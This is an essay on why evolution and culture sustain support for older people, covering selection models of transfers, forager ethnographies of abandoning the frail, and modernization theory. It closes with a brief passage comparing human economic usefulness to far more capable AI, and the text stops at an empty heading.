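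The evidence is stronger for the Indonesian island of Simeulue, near where the earthquake began. Its people are farmers and fishers rather than foragers. They had learned from a tradition they call *smong* to run for the hills if the sea drew back after a strong earthquake. Only a handful of the island's roughly 78,000 people died, while the tsunami killed a large share of the people in parts of nearby mainland Aceh. Hills close to the shore helped, but the tradition probably saved many lives because so many people acted on it.

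The tradition dates from a tsunami in 1907, which hardly anyone alive in 2004 could have remembered. Older people had preserved the warning by repeating it, but by 2004 their children and grandchildren knew it too and could act without asking them.

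## How much is an older person's help worth in surviving descendants?

Older people can help by gathering tubers, looking after children or warning of a tsunami, but these kinds of help have no natural unit in common. Evolutionary biologists compare them by their effect on how many descendants people leave, because natural selection depends on that number. Measuring this effect directly would mean following families for thousands of years, so biologists estimate it with mathematical models of when people give birth, produce food, eat and die.

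### From births to transfers

Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, counted only future births, so in his calculation selection against dying falls to zero once a woman can have no more children. Selection acts equally strongly against dying at 5 and at 15, because girls of both ages have all their births ahead of them. *The evolution of ageing* points out that Hamilton left his own 1964 theory of helping relatives out of the calculation.

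The calculation also wrongly predicts a low, steady death rate from birth to maturity, because babies die far more often than ten-year-olds.

Ronald Lee addressed both problems in *Rethinking the evolutionary theory of aging* (2003) by adding the transfers a person has still to make. In his model, the strength of selection against dying at age *a* is proportional to

(1 − *v*) × *B*(*a*) + *v* × *T*(*a*)

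*B*(*a*) is the share of a person's lifetime births still to come. *T*(*a*) is the share of their lifetime net transfers (what they give to others minus what they receive) still to come. The weight *v* lies between 0 and 1. If a species gives its young nothing after birth, *v* is 0 and only births count, as in Hamilton's calculation. If parents have reached the best balance between having more children and investing more in each, *v* is 1 and only transfers count. At that balance, an extra baby takes as much from the other children as it adds, so future births don't count separately. Lee thinks humans are close to this case.

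Suppose a woman of 55 can have no more children but has 30 percent of her lifetime's net giving ahead of her. The formula gives 0 if *v* is 0, 0.15 if it is 0.5, and 0.3 if it is 1. So selection still acts against her death if transfers have any weight.

The formula also explains why babies die so often. Over a whole life, a newborn can expect to receive as much as it gives, so *T* starts at zero. If the baby dies, its family can use the food it would have eaten to raise another child. A 12-year-old has already eaten years of food and has yet to do most of their giving, so a death at that age wastes much more. *T* peaks at about 18 to 20, when young foragers start to produce more than they eat.

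Lee (2014), in *Intergenerational Transfers, Social Arrangements, Life Histories, and the Elderly*, compared the model's predictions with death rates among the Ache. The predictions fit much better than Hamilton's, but Lee calls the match partly a coincidence, because the food data are uncertain and older people help in other ways too. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the model takes as given the ages at which people now give birth and produce food, and these probably evolved together with long life.

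In *The Challenges of Evolutionary Biodemography and the Example of Menopause*, Tuljapurkar (2024) uses the term "borrowed fitness" for what older people gain by helping younger relatives. Tuljapurkar regards Lee's account as the most general so far, but it includes only one sex. Some men father children in their fifties and later, so selection can favour genes that keep older men alive. Women inherit most of the same genes, so men's late fatherhood could explain some of women's long life, and older women's help would then explain less of it.

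### Why it matters who shares the food

In his 2003 calculation, Lee treated every sharing group as if it always had an average mix of ages. Real groups are small, and a mother's death can be disastrous for her children. To allow for this, Lee and Boe simulated a single-sex population that began with 100,000 individuals. Each inherited harmful mutations from its mother and could acquire new ones. How well individuals ate affected their chances of giving birth and of dying. The researchers simulated 75,000 years under several rules for sharing food.

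When the entire population shared all its food, survival after menopause almost disappeared. A woman's grandchildren would eat equally well whether she was alive or dead, so selection did not favor her survival. When each family shared only among the descendants of its oldest living woman, long life after menopause evolved. It also evolved in groups of 8 to 25 people, where families kept half their food and pooled the rest with mostly unrelated families.

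An older woman's surplus food can therefore benefit everyone who eats it without causing long life to evolve, because that requires enough of the benefit to reach her own relatives. Even with kin-based sharing, people in the simulations could expect somewhat fewer remaining years at 45 than real hunter-gatherers can, so food may be only part of the reason people live so long.

Lee and Boe also let populations with different sharing rules compete for the same land. The groups of 8 to 25 won if childhood diet had no effect on adult productivity, because they coped better with parents' deaths and with having many young children at once. But the single families won if eating well in childhood could raise adult production by up to 35 percent. Some of these families had several adults feeding only a few children, who grew up to be very productive. When the maximum increase was 25 percent, the larger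 groups won again. So the model doesn't settle how widely early humans should have shared their food.

### Davison and Gurven's calculation

Davison and Gurven also estimated what food from people of each age is worth in births. They assumed that a group pools all its food and gives everyone the same proportion of what they need. If the group produces 80 percent of the food it needs, a child who needs 1,500 kcal a day gets 1,200 and an adult who needs 2,500 gets 2,000.

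That proportion is the food ratio:

*E* = total food produced ÷ total food needed

Both totals take account of how many people survive to each age. The next step is to work out how a shortage affects births and deaths:

*Z* = *E* × (*γ* + 1) ÷ (*E* + *γ*)

The model multiplies birth rates by *Z* and divides death rates by it. *Z* equals 1 when everyone has enough to eat. The number *γ* (gamma) determines how harmful a shortage is. If *γ* is small, moderate shortages have little effect and only severe hunger does serious damage.

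If *E* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.3, *Z* is about 0.95, so births fall by about 5 percent and death rates rise by 6 percent. If *E* falls to 0.5, *Z* falls to 0.81, so births fall by 19 percent and death rates rise by 23 percent. With *γ* at 0.9, the same shortage would cut births by 32 percent.

Davison and Gurven assumed that a well-fed hunter-gatherer population would grow by 3 percent a year. They then reduced everyone's production by the same proportion until growth fell to 1 percent, the average for recent hunter-gatherers. For this moderately hungry population, they calculated how food from people of each age changes *E*, how *E* changes births and deaths, and how these change the population's growth.

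This gives the benefit to the group. To find how much of the benefit counts towards the giver's own inclusive fitness (the measure behind Hamilton's rule), they reduced it in two ways:

benefit to the giver = benefit to the group × (*r* ÷ 0.5) × *k*

Here *r* is the giver's average relatedness to the people in the sharing group. Dividing it by 0.5, the relatedness of a parent to a child, puts the result in the same unit as having one's own children. The reliability of cooperation, *k*, is the probability that group members follow the sharing rule, which includes giving to others later in life as others once gave to them.

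Productive value adds up these benefits over the years a person can still expect to live. It parallels reproductive value, a standard biological measure of the births a person can still expect to contribute. For forager women, productive value is higher than reproductive value through much of adulthood and declines more slowly. At 40, hunter-gatherers have 45 percent of their lifetime food contribution ahead of them but only 8 percent of their births. For chimpanzees at the same age, the figures are 7 and 4 percent.

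### What the surplus is worth at 50 and beyond

People over 50 make up 11 percent of the modelled hunter-gatherer population but provide almost a quarter of the total benefit from food. This is a finding about food rather than surviving descendants, because the model pools all food and a kilocalorie has the same effect whoever produced it. If relatedness and cooperation don't change with age, each age group's share of the benefit equals its share of the food.

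If *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, the food a woman provides between 50 and 80 is worth an estimated 3 to 5 extra children, depending on how strongly hunger affects births and deaths. If *r* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, it is worth only 0.7 to 0.8 extra children.

Suppose a woman's food helps her group as much as four extra births would. If everyone in the group were as closely related to her as her own children, and all of them always followed the sharing rule, this would count as four children for her. With the lower values of 0.2 for relatedness and 0.5 for sharing, it counts as 4 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) × 0.5, or 0.8. Weaker kinship and less reliable sharing therefore reduce the value to her of the same surplus by four-fifths.

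The lower estimate is much more realistic. For *r* to be 0.5, everyone in the group would have to be as closely related to her as her parents, children and full siblings are. Davison and Gurven report an average relatedness of close to 0.2 among people who share food in BaYaka and Agta camps, and only 0.08 to 0.11 across whole residential groups of hunter-gatherers and gardeners. At 0.1, with *k* still at 0.5, the example's figure of four children would fall to 0.4.

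Even a value of 0.4 would produce some selection for a longer life, whereas Hamilton's calculation gives none. Tuljapurkar expects significant genetic change to take several hundred to several thousand generations, so a weak advantage would have had time to produce it if the advantage was consistent.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the upper range of 3 to 5 children. Davison and Gurven put the benefit at 0.04 to 0.06 daughters a year. If sons are included, this comes to about 2.4 to 3.6 children over 30 years, so 5 looks high unless hunger has a stronger effect than those yearly figures assume. The estimate is also for a woman who lives to 80, which few foragers do.

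These figures don't subtract the food older people eat, which is a bigger problem for estimating an older person's residual value. Davison and Gurven describe an age group's contribution as what would be lost if everyone of that age became unable to forage. The group would still have to feed them. If they died instead, the group would lose their production but save the food they would have eaten.

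For example, a woman of 60 might produce 3,000 kcal a day and eat 2,000. The calculation counts all 3,000, although only 1,000 reaches anyone else. If it valued her food at three children, the value would fall to one after subtracting what she eats. A woman who produced 1,000 and ate 2,000 would still have a positive productive value, even though others would have more to eat without her. Lee's formula avoids this problem because it uses net transfers.

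### Did skilled foraging come before long life?

Hunting records can't settle this question. Davison and Gurven approached it by combining the births and deaths of humans with the food production of chimpanzees, and vice versa. Of all the combinations, sharing had the largest potential benefits when chimpanzees were given the production of human foragers. Adults then had large surpluses, and better food could prevent many deaths because chimpanzees have high death rates. When humans were given chimpanzees' production, adults had little surplus to share, however long they lived.

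Davison and Gurven conclude that skilled foraging probably came before long life. This is plausible, but the result depends on chimpanzees pooling food according to need, which they don't do. They would also need to forage as well as humans, and they get only 217 kcal an hour, less than a third of what hunter-gatherers get. Evidence from other animals doesn't clearly support this order either. Birds that help one another raise young tend to live longer, but *Senescence*, a review of theories of ageing, reports that long life probably came first. Dangers such as predators killed fewer adults, which gave generations more time together in which to cooperate.

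### The modelled gain from teaching

Davison and Gurven also estimated the value of teaching. They assumed that children receive ten years of instruction from age 10 and learn foraging skills twice as fast as they would without it, while teaching reduces the teachers' own food production by only 1 percent. With *r* at 0.5, *k* at 1 and teachers of the best age, population growth rises from 1 percent a year to 1.06 percent if hunger has a weak effect on births and deaths, and to 1.12 percent if it has a strong one.

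These small differences compound. With uninterrupted growth, a population with the smaller gain would be about 1.8 times as large after 1,000 years as one without teaching, and a population with the larger gain would be about 3.3 times as large. The best age for teachers is higher when teaching takes more resources.

The doubling of learning speed is an assumption, and the Pemba results are a reason to doubt it. But the model counts only the food that pupils later produce, so it leaves out any lives saved by what they learn.

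### What if women kept having children?

Davison and Gurven take as given the age at which women stop having children. Hagen simulated what would happen to a family's food supply if the mother stopped having children earlier or later. The typical hunter-gatherer woman has her last child at about 38. The table shows the results when women have a child every three years from age 20, averaged over many assumptions about skill and production. The balance is what the family produces minus what it eats, averaged over the years when the mother is between 20 and 80.

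| Mother's age at last birth | Births per woman | Average balance, kcal a day | Mother's age when the family first has a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.8 | +225 | 36 |
| 38 | 6.1 | −40 | 45 |
| 50 | 8.8 | −332 | 57 |
| 60 | 10.3 | −503 | 68 |

A negative average means the family's later surpluses are too small to make up for its earlier deficits. If all families were like this, there wouldn't be enough food for everyone, however they shared it. Families in which the mother has her last child at 38 come close to breaking even, and with four years between births they average a surplus of 148 kcal a day.

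Ending births earlier helps because no new children arrive while the older ones become more productive. In a separate model of a whole population, food ran short without children's own foraging except where adult production was highest. As the children grow up and leave home, their parents have food to spare for other families, including their grown children's.

Young adults can also help. In Hagen's simulations, men in their early twenties produced a surplus under 76 percent of the assumptions about skill and production, and women of that age under 52 percent. In many hunter-gatherer societies, a young man works for his bride's family, so his surplus may feed her younger siblings. The value of an older couple's food therefore depends partly on how many other people have food to spare.

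Hagen concludes that menopause was a necessary part of the human way of life. The simulations show convincingly that most forager families could not have fed many more children, but they are weaker evidence that women had to stop having children at around 40. With births four years apart and a last birth at 50, women have 6.5 children and the average balance is −78 kcal a day. With births three years apart, the figures are not very different, at 6.1 children and −40 kcal a day. Wider spacing could therefore have solved much of the same problem.

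Stopping early also helped because parents often died. By the time a mother would have been 50, on average only one of the two parents was still alive. With births every three years, the surviving parent would have about 1.2 dependent children if the mother's last birth was at 38, compared with 2.6, some of them very young, if births continued until 60.

The model adds up food surpluses and deficits without specifying who gives food to whom, so the helper could be a grandmother, a grandfather or an unmarried man. It also leaves out the possibility that families work harder or delay the next birth when food is short. Hagen acknowledges that these responses would make late births less of a burden.

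### How much depends on the assumptions?

Davison and Gurven used only women's production and consumption, which they consider conservative because older men have much larger surpluses in several societies. Including men would probably increase the total value of the food older people produce, but it might not increase older people's share of everyone's food, because men also produce more in their prime.

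The effect of hunger on births and deaths, *γ*, is harder to check. Davison and Gurven tried a wide range of values because nobody knows the right one. The ages at which help matters most hardly changed, but the size of the benefit did. The calculation also assumes that more food would prevent deaths. If many people die violently, as among the Hiwi, an older woman's food saves fewer lives than the model predicts.

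The value of older people's food also depends on how much the group needs it. Older gardeners produce larger surpluses than older hunter-gatherers, but their food adds slightly less to the group's growth because more of their children already survive.

The rule for sharing food is another assumption. Real people favour close relatives, and some take more than they give. Davison and Gurven represent all of this with *r* and *k*, and do not model why anyone follows the rule. Hooper and colleagues note that Lee's models let people of different ages borrow and lend resources without cost. In a real camp, a young man might prefer to keep his meat or give it to a possible partner, and the old might go hungry even if sharing would benefit the group.

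Food is also only part of what older people do for others. *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population* sets out a framework that counts any helpful or harmful behaviour by its effect on others' survival and reproduction. The framework could include childcare and the harm an old person does by taking food from hungry children, but someone would first have to measure these effects.

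### Evolved benefit and motive

These models explain how genes that help people stay alive and productive at 60 could have spread, but not why a woman feeds her 75-year-old mother. People can act in ways that increase their number of descendants without intending to or knowing it. For example, eating helps people survive and have children, but they eat because they are hungry.

These values also don't measure people's feelings. In Lee's model, selection acts more weakly against the death of a newborn than against that of a 12-year-old because the family has invested less in the newborn, but that doesn't mean parents care little about their babies.

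The models mostly cover food going from older people to younger ones. Lee defines a transfer as a gift without return, and describes a chain in which children who received food later feed their own children instead of repaying their parents. Grown Tsimane children who feed their ageing mothers don't fit this pattern.

A general attachment to family could explain what they do, and it may have spread partly because it also leads people to feed productive relatives through an illness. Suppose a woman of 55 is ill for two months and needs 2,000 kcal a day from others, or 120,000 kcal in total. If she recovers and produces a surplus of 1,000 kcal a day for ten years, she provides 3.65 million kcal.

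A woman of 78 given the same care might never provide enough help to make up for it. But a tendency to feed sick parents could still spread if it saved enough productive people to make up for the food given to those who never recovered. Caregivers often couldn't know whether a sick person would work again.

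## What happens to the old when their usefulness ends?

If foragers support old people in return for what they still provide, support should shrink when that value runs out. If it continues, people must have another reason to give it.

Old people can lose their value when their bodies fail, so that they bring in less food and need more care, or when younger people stop needing what they know. The second case better shows whether people treat the old worse for being less useful. A grandmother who can no longer walk is less useful and also needs more care, so relatives who stop feeding her may be responding to either change. An old storyteller whose listeners have bought a radio needs no more care than before. If people then treat him worse, the more likely reason is that he has become less useful.

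### How many societies kill or abandon the old?

In 1945, the American sociologist Leo Simmons published the first large comparison of how societies treat old people. His later summary of the results, *Aging in Primitive Societies*, reports that nearly a third of 71 peoples around the world had a custom of killing old people violently. He considered neglect and abandonment fairly common too, but gives no count. According to Simmons, every known people recognised a point in extreme old age when a person's life no longer seemed worthwhile to others. Some called it the "useless stage" or the "sleeping period". Peoples differed in when they thought this stage began and what they did about it.

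In 1981, the anthropologists Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman asked whether non-industrial societies treated the aged as an asset or a burden. Glascock's work separates able old people, who still function fully, from frail ones, who struggle with even basic tasks. Sokolovsky reports in *Status of Older People* that Glascock found that about a fifth of societies in a worldwide sample killed some of their old people, and that the victims were mostly frail. The Union of International Associations cites another comparison of about 95 societies that found lower figures.

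| Comparison | Societies | Killing of old people | Other harmful treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | 71 | Nearly a third | Abandonment "fairly frequent" |
| Glascock, as Sokolovsky reports it | Worldwide sample | About a fifth | Some unsupportive treatment in 84 percent |
| Cited by the Union of International Associations | About 95 | 13, or 14 percent | Abandonment or exposure in 9, or 9 percent |

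The figure of 84 percent covers many kinds of unsupportive treatment, and it includes societies that also looked after old people. Few societies in Glascock's sample treated all old people alike, and many supported some while hastening the deaths of others. For example, the same camp could respect a woman of 62 who still dug tubers and abandon her at 75 when she could no longer stand.

That contrast is some evidence that support depends on usefulness, because the woman has the same children and the same past at both ages. But she also needs much more from others to stay alive at 75, so the contrast doesn't show which change mattered.

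The counts are also of societies rather than people. If relatives killed one frail person in a famine and an ethnographer heard about it, a researcher might put that society in the same category as one that killed most of its frail people. So we can't use the counts to estimate how likely an old forager was to die this way. The samples include farmers and herders as well as foragers, and settled people can keep a frail person at home more easily.

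Missing information is another problem. Maxwell and Silverman point out that most ethnographies mention old people only in passing, if at all. Suppose killing occurs in 20 of 100 societies and ethnographers always record it, but they describe how people treat the frail in only half of the other 80. A researcher who leaves out the 40 societies without information will find killing in 20 of 60, or a third. A researcher who counts societies without information as having no killing will get the right answer, a fifth, but would get a tenth if ethnographers had missed half the killings. Differences in how researchers treat these gaps could account for much of the spread between a seventh and a third.

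### Hearsay, consent and hunger

Some of the reports behind these counts are also unreliable. Sokolovsky considers Simmons's book vital but says its methods have serious flaws, and the anthropologist Robert Maxwell also faults its methods. Few outsiders have seen an old person killed, and people often tell such stories about their neighbours or ancestors. Japanese legends describe families leaving old women on mountains, and Swedish legends describe old people jumping or being thrown from cliffs, but there is no good evidence that either was ever a custom. When Anja Schulte reviewed the sources on native North America in 2001, she found that many writers had relied on hearsay or copied one another without saying so. She also found some sound evidence of killing. Inuit families, for example, sometimes left old people to die, but rarely outside famines.

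In many accounts, the old person asks to die. Simmons quotes a 1916 report that the Inuit of Labrador treated old people with great respect, but killed them when life became a burden, usually at their own wish. TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* describes a similar practice among the Chukchi of Siberia, in which an old person requests death. If these requests were sincere, relatives weren't simply withdrawing support from someone who wanted it. But a son who has killed his father has a reason to tell a visitor that his father asked him to. Old people may also ask because they know others think they should.

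Hunger makes the motive even harder to identify. According to the TED article, Jared Diamond notes that killing the old typically occurs in communities that are nomadic or live in harsh climates with little food. Simmons likewise thought these practices began in dire necessity. He describes how families who had to move on left a helpless parent with water, food, fuel and a lighted fire.

Suppose two parents, two children and a frail grandmother need 8,500 kcal a day, including 1,500 for the grandmother, but have only 6,000. Feeding her fully leaves the other four with 4,500 of the 7,000 they need, or 64 percent. Without her they would have all 6,000, or 86 percent. A family that loved her and expected nothing in return might still let her die to save the children. The same family might feed her for years if it had 10,000 kcal a day. So abandoning an old person in a famine is weak evidence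 that the family's earlier support was given in return for work.

Killing by people who have enough food and don't need to move would be stronger evidence. Simmons reports that such customs usually faded in better conditions but often outlasted the hardship that created them, especially where people feared the dead. He also found that relatives sometimes wanted to give up the practice before the old did. But once killing becomes a ritual, people may do it because it is expected, without weighing what the old person still provides.

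### The Ache

The most direct forager account comes from Hill and Hurtado's 1996 book on the Ache. The BBC's *What happens when we're too old to be 'useful'?* quotes a man who told them, "I customarily killed old women." He said grandmothers helped with chores and minded children, but people couldn't be sentimental once a woman was too old to be useful. Ache bands customarily sent old men away instead and told them never to return.

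Despite this difference, Ache people stopped supporting old men too, and a frail man alone in the forest would probably soon die. In both cases, the band stopped supporting someone when they could no longer contribute, as we would expect if it gave support in exchange for continuing value.

This man was describing his own actions, so his account is much better evidence than a rumour about another people. But it is one man's memory and can't show what share of old Ache people died this way. About a quarter of adult deaths among the forest-living Ache came at 71 or later, so bands can't have killed or expelled everyone whose strength was failing. Conditions were also sometimes desperate. DoBeS, an archive of endangered languages, records deforestation and attacks by Paraguayan colonists between 1959 and 1978, and a band running from attackers has more reason to leave behind someone who can't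 keep up.

The Ache did support people who weren't working. *From the womb to the tomb* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which Ache people were sick on 21 percent of sampled days, in a society known for sharing food widely. If the Ache fed a sick hunter of 35 but killed a woman who would never work again, they may have cared less about what people were producing that day than about what they were likely to provide in future.

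### People whom others keep feeding

Among the !Kung, by contrast, frail old people expected others to feed them and didn't apologise for producing too little, according to Harriet Rosenberg, an anthropologist who studied how the !Kung cared for old people in the 1980s. Many complained loudly of neglect, including some whose relatives looked after them well. Old people without living children could also count on care from others. It is hard to explain this care as a return for work, particularly because the old people themselves spoke of it as something they were owed.

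But by then, many !Kung had settled near permanent water and had access to livestock or government food. Feeding a frail person in a village takes much less effort than carrying one between camps. Rosenberg's findings show that people who had recently been foragers supported the frail, but not that they could always have done so while they were nomadic.

The food that grown Tsimane children give their ageing mothers is a clear case of upward transfers, from younger to older people. But these mothers weren't necessarily frail, and many may still have produced most of their own food.

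Gurven and colleagues expect younger people to support older people as long as the older people contribute more than they consume, in food or in other ways. They suspect that other kinds of help make up for declining food production for perhaps a decade, after which an old person's total contribution falls quickly. They therefore expect people in their eighties to receive little support, and extreme frailty to lead to suicide or to open or hidden killing. These are predictions, since the researchers didn't track what happened to frail Tsimane people.

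The predictions are also difficult to disprove, because a researcher can explain any gift to an unproductive old person by pointing to help that nobody measured. Some of that help is real. Between 2005 and 2006, the team interviewed 671 Tsimane people about illness, crop failure, family breakdown and conflict, and they often named helpers over 60. Seventeen people had lived apart from their parents as children while the parents were still alive, nearly always after a divorce, and 16 of them had lived with grandparents. A grandmother who takes in a child may be worth more to her family than one would judge from the food she grows. To test the predictions properly, researchers would need to list the kinds of help that count before looking at who gets fed.

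The same interviews show that people can be fed while unable to work, at least for a short time. Of the adults who had recently been too ill to get out of bed, 99 percent had received food from others. These illnesses lasted about nine days on average, and most of the patients could expect to work again. An old person who can no longer work usually doesn't recover. If children feed a bedridden mother of 80 as well as they would feed one of 45, the work she might do later can't be their main reason. The published results combine adults of all ages, so they can't show whether children feed both equally well.

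### When knowledge becomes outdated or easy to get

Knowledge can lose its value because the world changes and the knowledge no longer works, or because people can get it elsewhere. A song that names a waterhole becomes outdated if the waterhole dries up for good. If someone prints a reliable map, the song is still accurate, but people no longer have to ask the old man who knows it.

Dominik Deffner and Richard McElreath used a 2022 model to examine when people benefit from learning from the old. People in the model can work out a useful behaviour for themselves or copy it from someone else. Those who behave in ways that suit their environment are more likely to survive, so as a generation ages, such behaviour becomes more common among its surviving members. Deffner and McElreath call this demographic filtering.

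Suppose half of all 20-year-olds know how to prepare a poisonous root safely. If 2 percent of those who know die each year, compared with 4 percent of the rest, about 70 percent of the survivors at age 60 will know how, even if nobody learns anything new. A learner who copies a random 60-year-old is more likely to get it right than one who copies a random 20-year-old. But if not knowing raises the yearly risk of death only from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, the share rises only to 51 percent, and the age of the person copied hardly matters.

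Deffner and McElreath found that old people are most likely to have the better behaviour when the environment is stable and the behaviour is hard to acquire but important for survival. In their simulations, a preference for copying older people evolved readily only when copying often went wrong. A preference for copying younger people served as a compromise between relying on others and working things out alone.

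The faster methods change, the more likely it is that something a person learned long ago and never updated is now wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a method stops working for good. What a man of 60 learned at 20 then has a 67 percent chance of still being right. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, this falls to 13 percent, while something he learned five years ago has a 77 percent chance. When change is rapid, someone who learned recently is therefore a better guide than someone with more experience who hasn't kept up.

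The model deals with whom people should copy, and it doesn't predict whether they will feed their teachers. A boy can learn to prepare the root by watching his grandfather and give him nothing in return. The model also leaves out books, schools and machines, which can make an old person's knowledge less scarce even in a world that never changes.

### Schools, radios and satellite receivers

Some evidence suggests that old people have lost standing in this way, but it is weaker than we might expect from the model's clear logic. Schniter (2014) writes in *Older Adults' Contributions to the Tsimane Forager-Farmer Economy* that schools, radio, television and the internet are reducing the perceived value of the music and stories that old Tsimane people know best. He adds that cane liquor from merchants is replacing the home-brewed beer that families gather to drink, so old people have fewer occasions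 to perform.

This claim comes from an essay accompanying photographs, and Schniter doesn't compare how people treated elders before and after the schools and radios came. He also says that kin and non-kin still generally support older Tsimane people, but that it is uncertain whether this will last. Although radio can compete with elders' storytelling, it can't settle family quarrels, and one reason people give for respecting elders is that they know how to plan work and keep relatives on good terms.

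*Chapter 12 Aging and the Elderly*, from a sociology textbook, gives a similar account of the San of southern Africa, who include the !Kung. It reports that old people lost status and respect as their communities moved from foraging to farming and herding, and suggests that younger people may no longer have needed their knowledge of the old ways. But the change also brought more inequality and less sharing. An old woman could lose support because her neighbours had become less generous to everyone, even if they valued her knowledge as much as ever.

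In 2005, Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs studied how satellite receivers were replacing traditional navigation among Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. Hunters traditionally found their way by winds, snowdrifts, stars and landmarks, which they learned to read over years of travelling with experienced people. A satellite receiver lets a young hunter reach a place without this training. It also works in fog, which hides many of the traditional signs.

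A GPS receiver replaces only part of what an experienced traveller knows. It can direct a hunter straight over thin ice, and its batteries can fail in the cold. The old skills are then most valuable to a hunter who relied on the receiver and never learned them. Suppose a young hunter without help would lose his way on one trip in 10, and a receiver reduces this to one in 200. An elder's guidance would then prevent a twentieth as many emergencies, though each may be as dangerous as before. The hunter may reasonably decide not to spend years learning from elders, and the community could lose the skills while they still sometimes save lives.

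Aporta and Higgs describe older hunters' worries about this loss of skill, but not a decline in the food or care that old people received. The other cases also lack evidence of such a decline. Respect and support often go together, but an old man can still be fed after people stop listening to him.

### Does modernization lower the standing of the old?

Donald Cowgill and Lowell Holmes proposed a general theory in their 1972 book *Aging and Modernization*. Using studies of fourteen societies, they argued that old people lose status as societies modernize. Cowgill later described several ways in which this could happen:

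- Better medicine keeps more people alive into old age, so old and young compete for jobs and the old have to retire.
- New technology creates work for which old people's skills are no use.
- Young people move to cities and live apart from their parents.
- Schools teach children things their parents never learned.

Only the second and last of these are about knowledge. Since they usually happen at the same time as the others, a decline in status can't show how much schooling contributed.

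Sokolovsky calls Cowgill and Holmes's ideas "a most controversial stimulus" to later research. Historians have questioned when the old lost standing and whether they were ever secure. In 1977, David Hackett Fischer argued that old people in the United States began to lose standing between about 1770 and 1820, before most of the country had factories or large cities. Simmons's evidence also doesn't fit a steady decline in the position of the old from foraging to industrial societies. He found that the old had the most opportunities to be useful in settled farming societies, where they could move gradually to lighter work, and fewer among people who lived by collecting and hunting.

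The theory also treats the old as one group. If most traditional societies valued able old people but not frail ones, comparing respected village elders with neglected nursing-home patients would exaggerate the effect of modernization. A fairer comparison would match old people by how frail they are.

The research Sokolovsky reviews also suggests that knowledge doesn't always protect old people. They were treated better where they administered affairs or gave advice, but the belief that they had supernatural powers to transform things could put them in danger. In Europe between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, most people burned for witchcraft were middle-aged and older women.

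### Rights that don't depend on usefulness

Property can protect someone who has stopped being useful, because a helpless man may still decide who inherits his cattle. The anthropologists Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell proposed in 1981 that old people's position depends on what they contribute, how much of a burden they are and how much control they have over resources that others want. Sokolovsky notes that nobody has tested the whole proposal on a large sample of societies.

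Simmons argues that an owner doesn't have to be strong to keep property, because custom and other people enforce the right to it. He found some property rights among foragers, but much firmer ones among herders and farmers. *Cultural Transmission, Technology, and Treatment of the Elderly* (2024) observes that old people in modern economies can usually support themselves with help from government benefits.

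With these rights, people's support doesn't depend on their current usefulness, but the rights aren't the same as kindness and last only while others respect them. Among the Samburu, cattle herders in Kenya, old men hold power through their herds, large households and ritual ties to ancestors, while widows cannot remarry and suffer material hardship. The old men and the widows may be equally frail, but only the men control much that younger people need.

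### Why would anyone feed a frail person?

Apart from property and power, there are three main explanations for why relatives feed a frail person. They may expect useful help in future, they may be repaying past help, or they may care about the person and expect nothing in return. One family can have all three motives, but in some cases the motives would lead to different behaviour.

| Person who needs food | Expected future help | Repayment | Care without return |
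|---|---|---|---|
| Dying mother who raised her children well | Support ends | Support continues | Support continues |
| Sick man of 45 who has never helped anyone but should recover | Support continues | No support | Support continues if others care about him |
| Person disabled since childhood who can't work | No support | No support | Support continues |
| Frail stranger who alone knows where to find water in a drought | Support continues until others know | No support | Depends on sympathy for strangers |

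The Ache man's account fits expected future help best. Among the !Kung, support for frail people with no children fits care without return, or a general duty to share, better than either kind of exchange. The Tsimane transfers fit all three explanations, because the women may still have been useful, had helped their children for decades and were presumably loved.

Unlike the other explanations, repayment has trouble explaining why a son would support his mother once she is helpless, since she can no longer punish him for refusing or give him anything in return. Other people may have to enforce the debt, for example by refusing to share with a man who neglects his parents. A son may also support his mother to set an example for his own children.

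Setting an example for his own children is probably too weak an incentive for a son to feed his elderly mother. Suppose he gives her 1,500 kcal a day for her last three years, or about 1.6 million kcal. Suppose also that this makes his children 50 percentage points more likely to do the same for him, and that he has a 30 percent chance of living long enough to need it. He can then expect to get back 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.6 million, or about 0.25 million kcal. Food may be worth more to him when he is helpless than it is now, but it would have to be worth more than six times as much for him to come out ahead. If many sons provide this kind of care, they more likely do so because of affection, duty or pressure from neighbours.

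Repayment is difficult to separate from affection, because people tend to become attached to those who look after them. Researchers could compare fathers who stayed with fathers who left. Both are equally related to their children, but only those who stayed gave years of help. If grown children feed the fathers who stayed and neglect the others, relatedness alone can't explain the difference, but the children could be acting out of gratitude or love.

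People disabled since childhood provide a clearer test. They have little to repay and little prospect of producing a surplus, so long-term support for them would be good evidence of care without return. It would help to know whether they continue to get food after their parents die, and in bad years as well as good ones.

The most useful study of old age would follow people from when they can no longer fetch their own water until they die. It would record who feeds them, what they still do for others, whom they helped earlier and how much food the camp has. Snapshots of a whole population, such as Hooper's Tsimane sample, contain too few people at this stage.

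How long the old stayed frail matters as much as why others cared for them. Simmons believed that few people in earlier societies reached the helpless stage and that almost none survived long in it. Feeding someone 1,500 kcal a day for three weeks takes 31,500 kcal, about a fiftieth of what three years would take. A family might do that out of habit, hope or affection without having to decide how much it was willing to give up. Even with good evidence that foragers fed the dying for a few weeks, we would therefore know little about whether they would have supported many helpless people for decades.

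## Would human work still be worth its cost to far more capable AI?

An older forager's work pays for their support under three conditions:

- Over the years they have left, they provide more than their upkeep takes, counting services as well as food.
- Nobody else could provide the same things more cheaply.
- The people who support them are the ones who benefit.

A Tsimane grandmother of 60 can meet all of these conditions. She grows more than she eats, her daughter has no spare time to take over her work, and much of her surplus goes to her own family.

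People would find the conditions harder to meet alongside AI systems that do every kind of work better and faster. Supporting people takes land and energy that could be used to run computers. Another copy of the AI could replace a person, and it would need only computing power to run. Foragers already gain less from giving away surplus when the recipients are distant kin or sharing is unreliable, and AI systems have no human relatives. Ownership, trade or law would have to give AI systems, or whoever controls them, a reason to support people.

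### A worked example of comparative advantage

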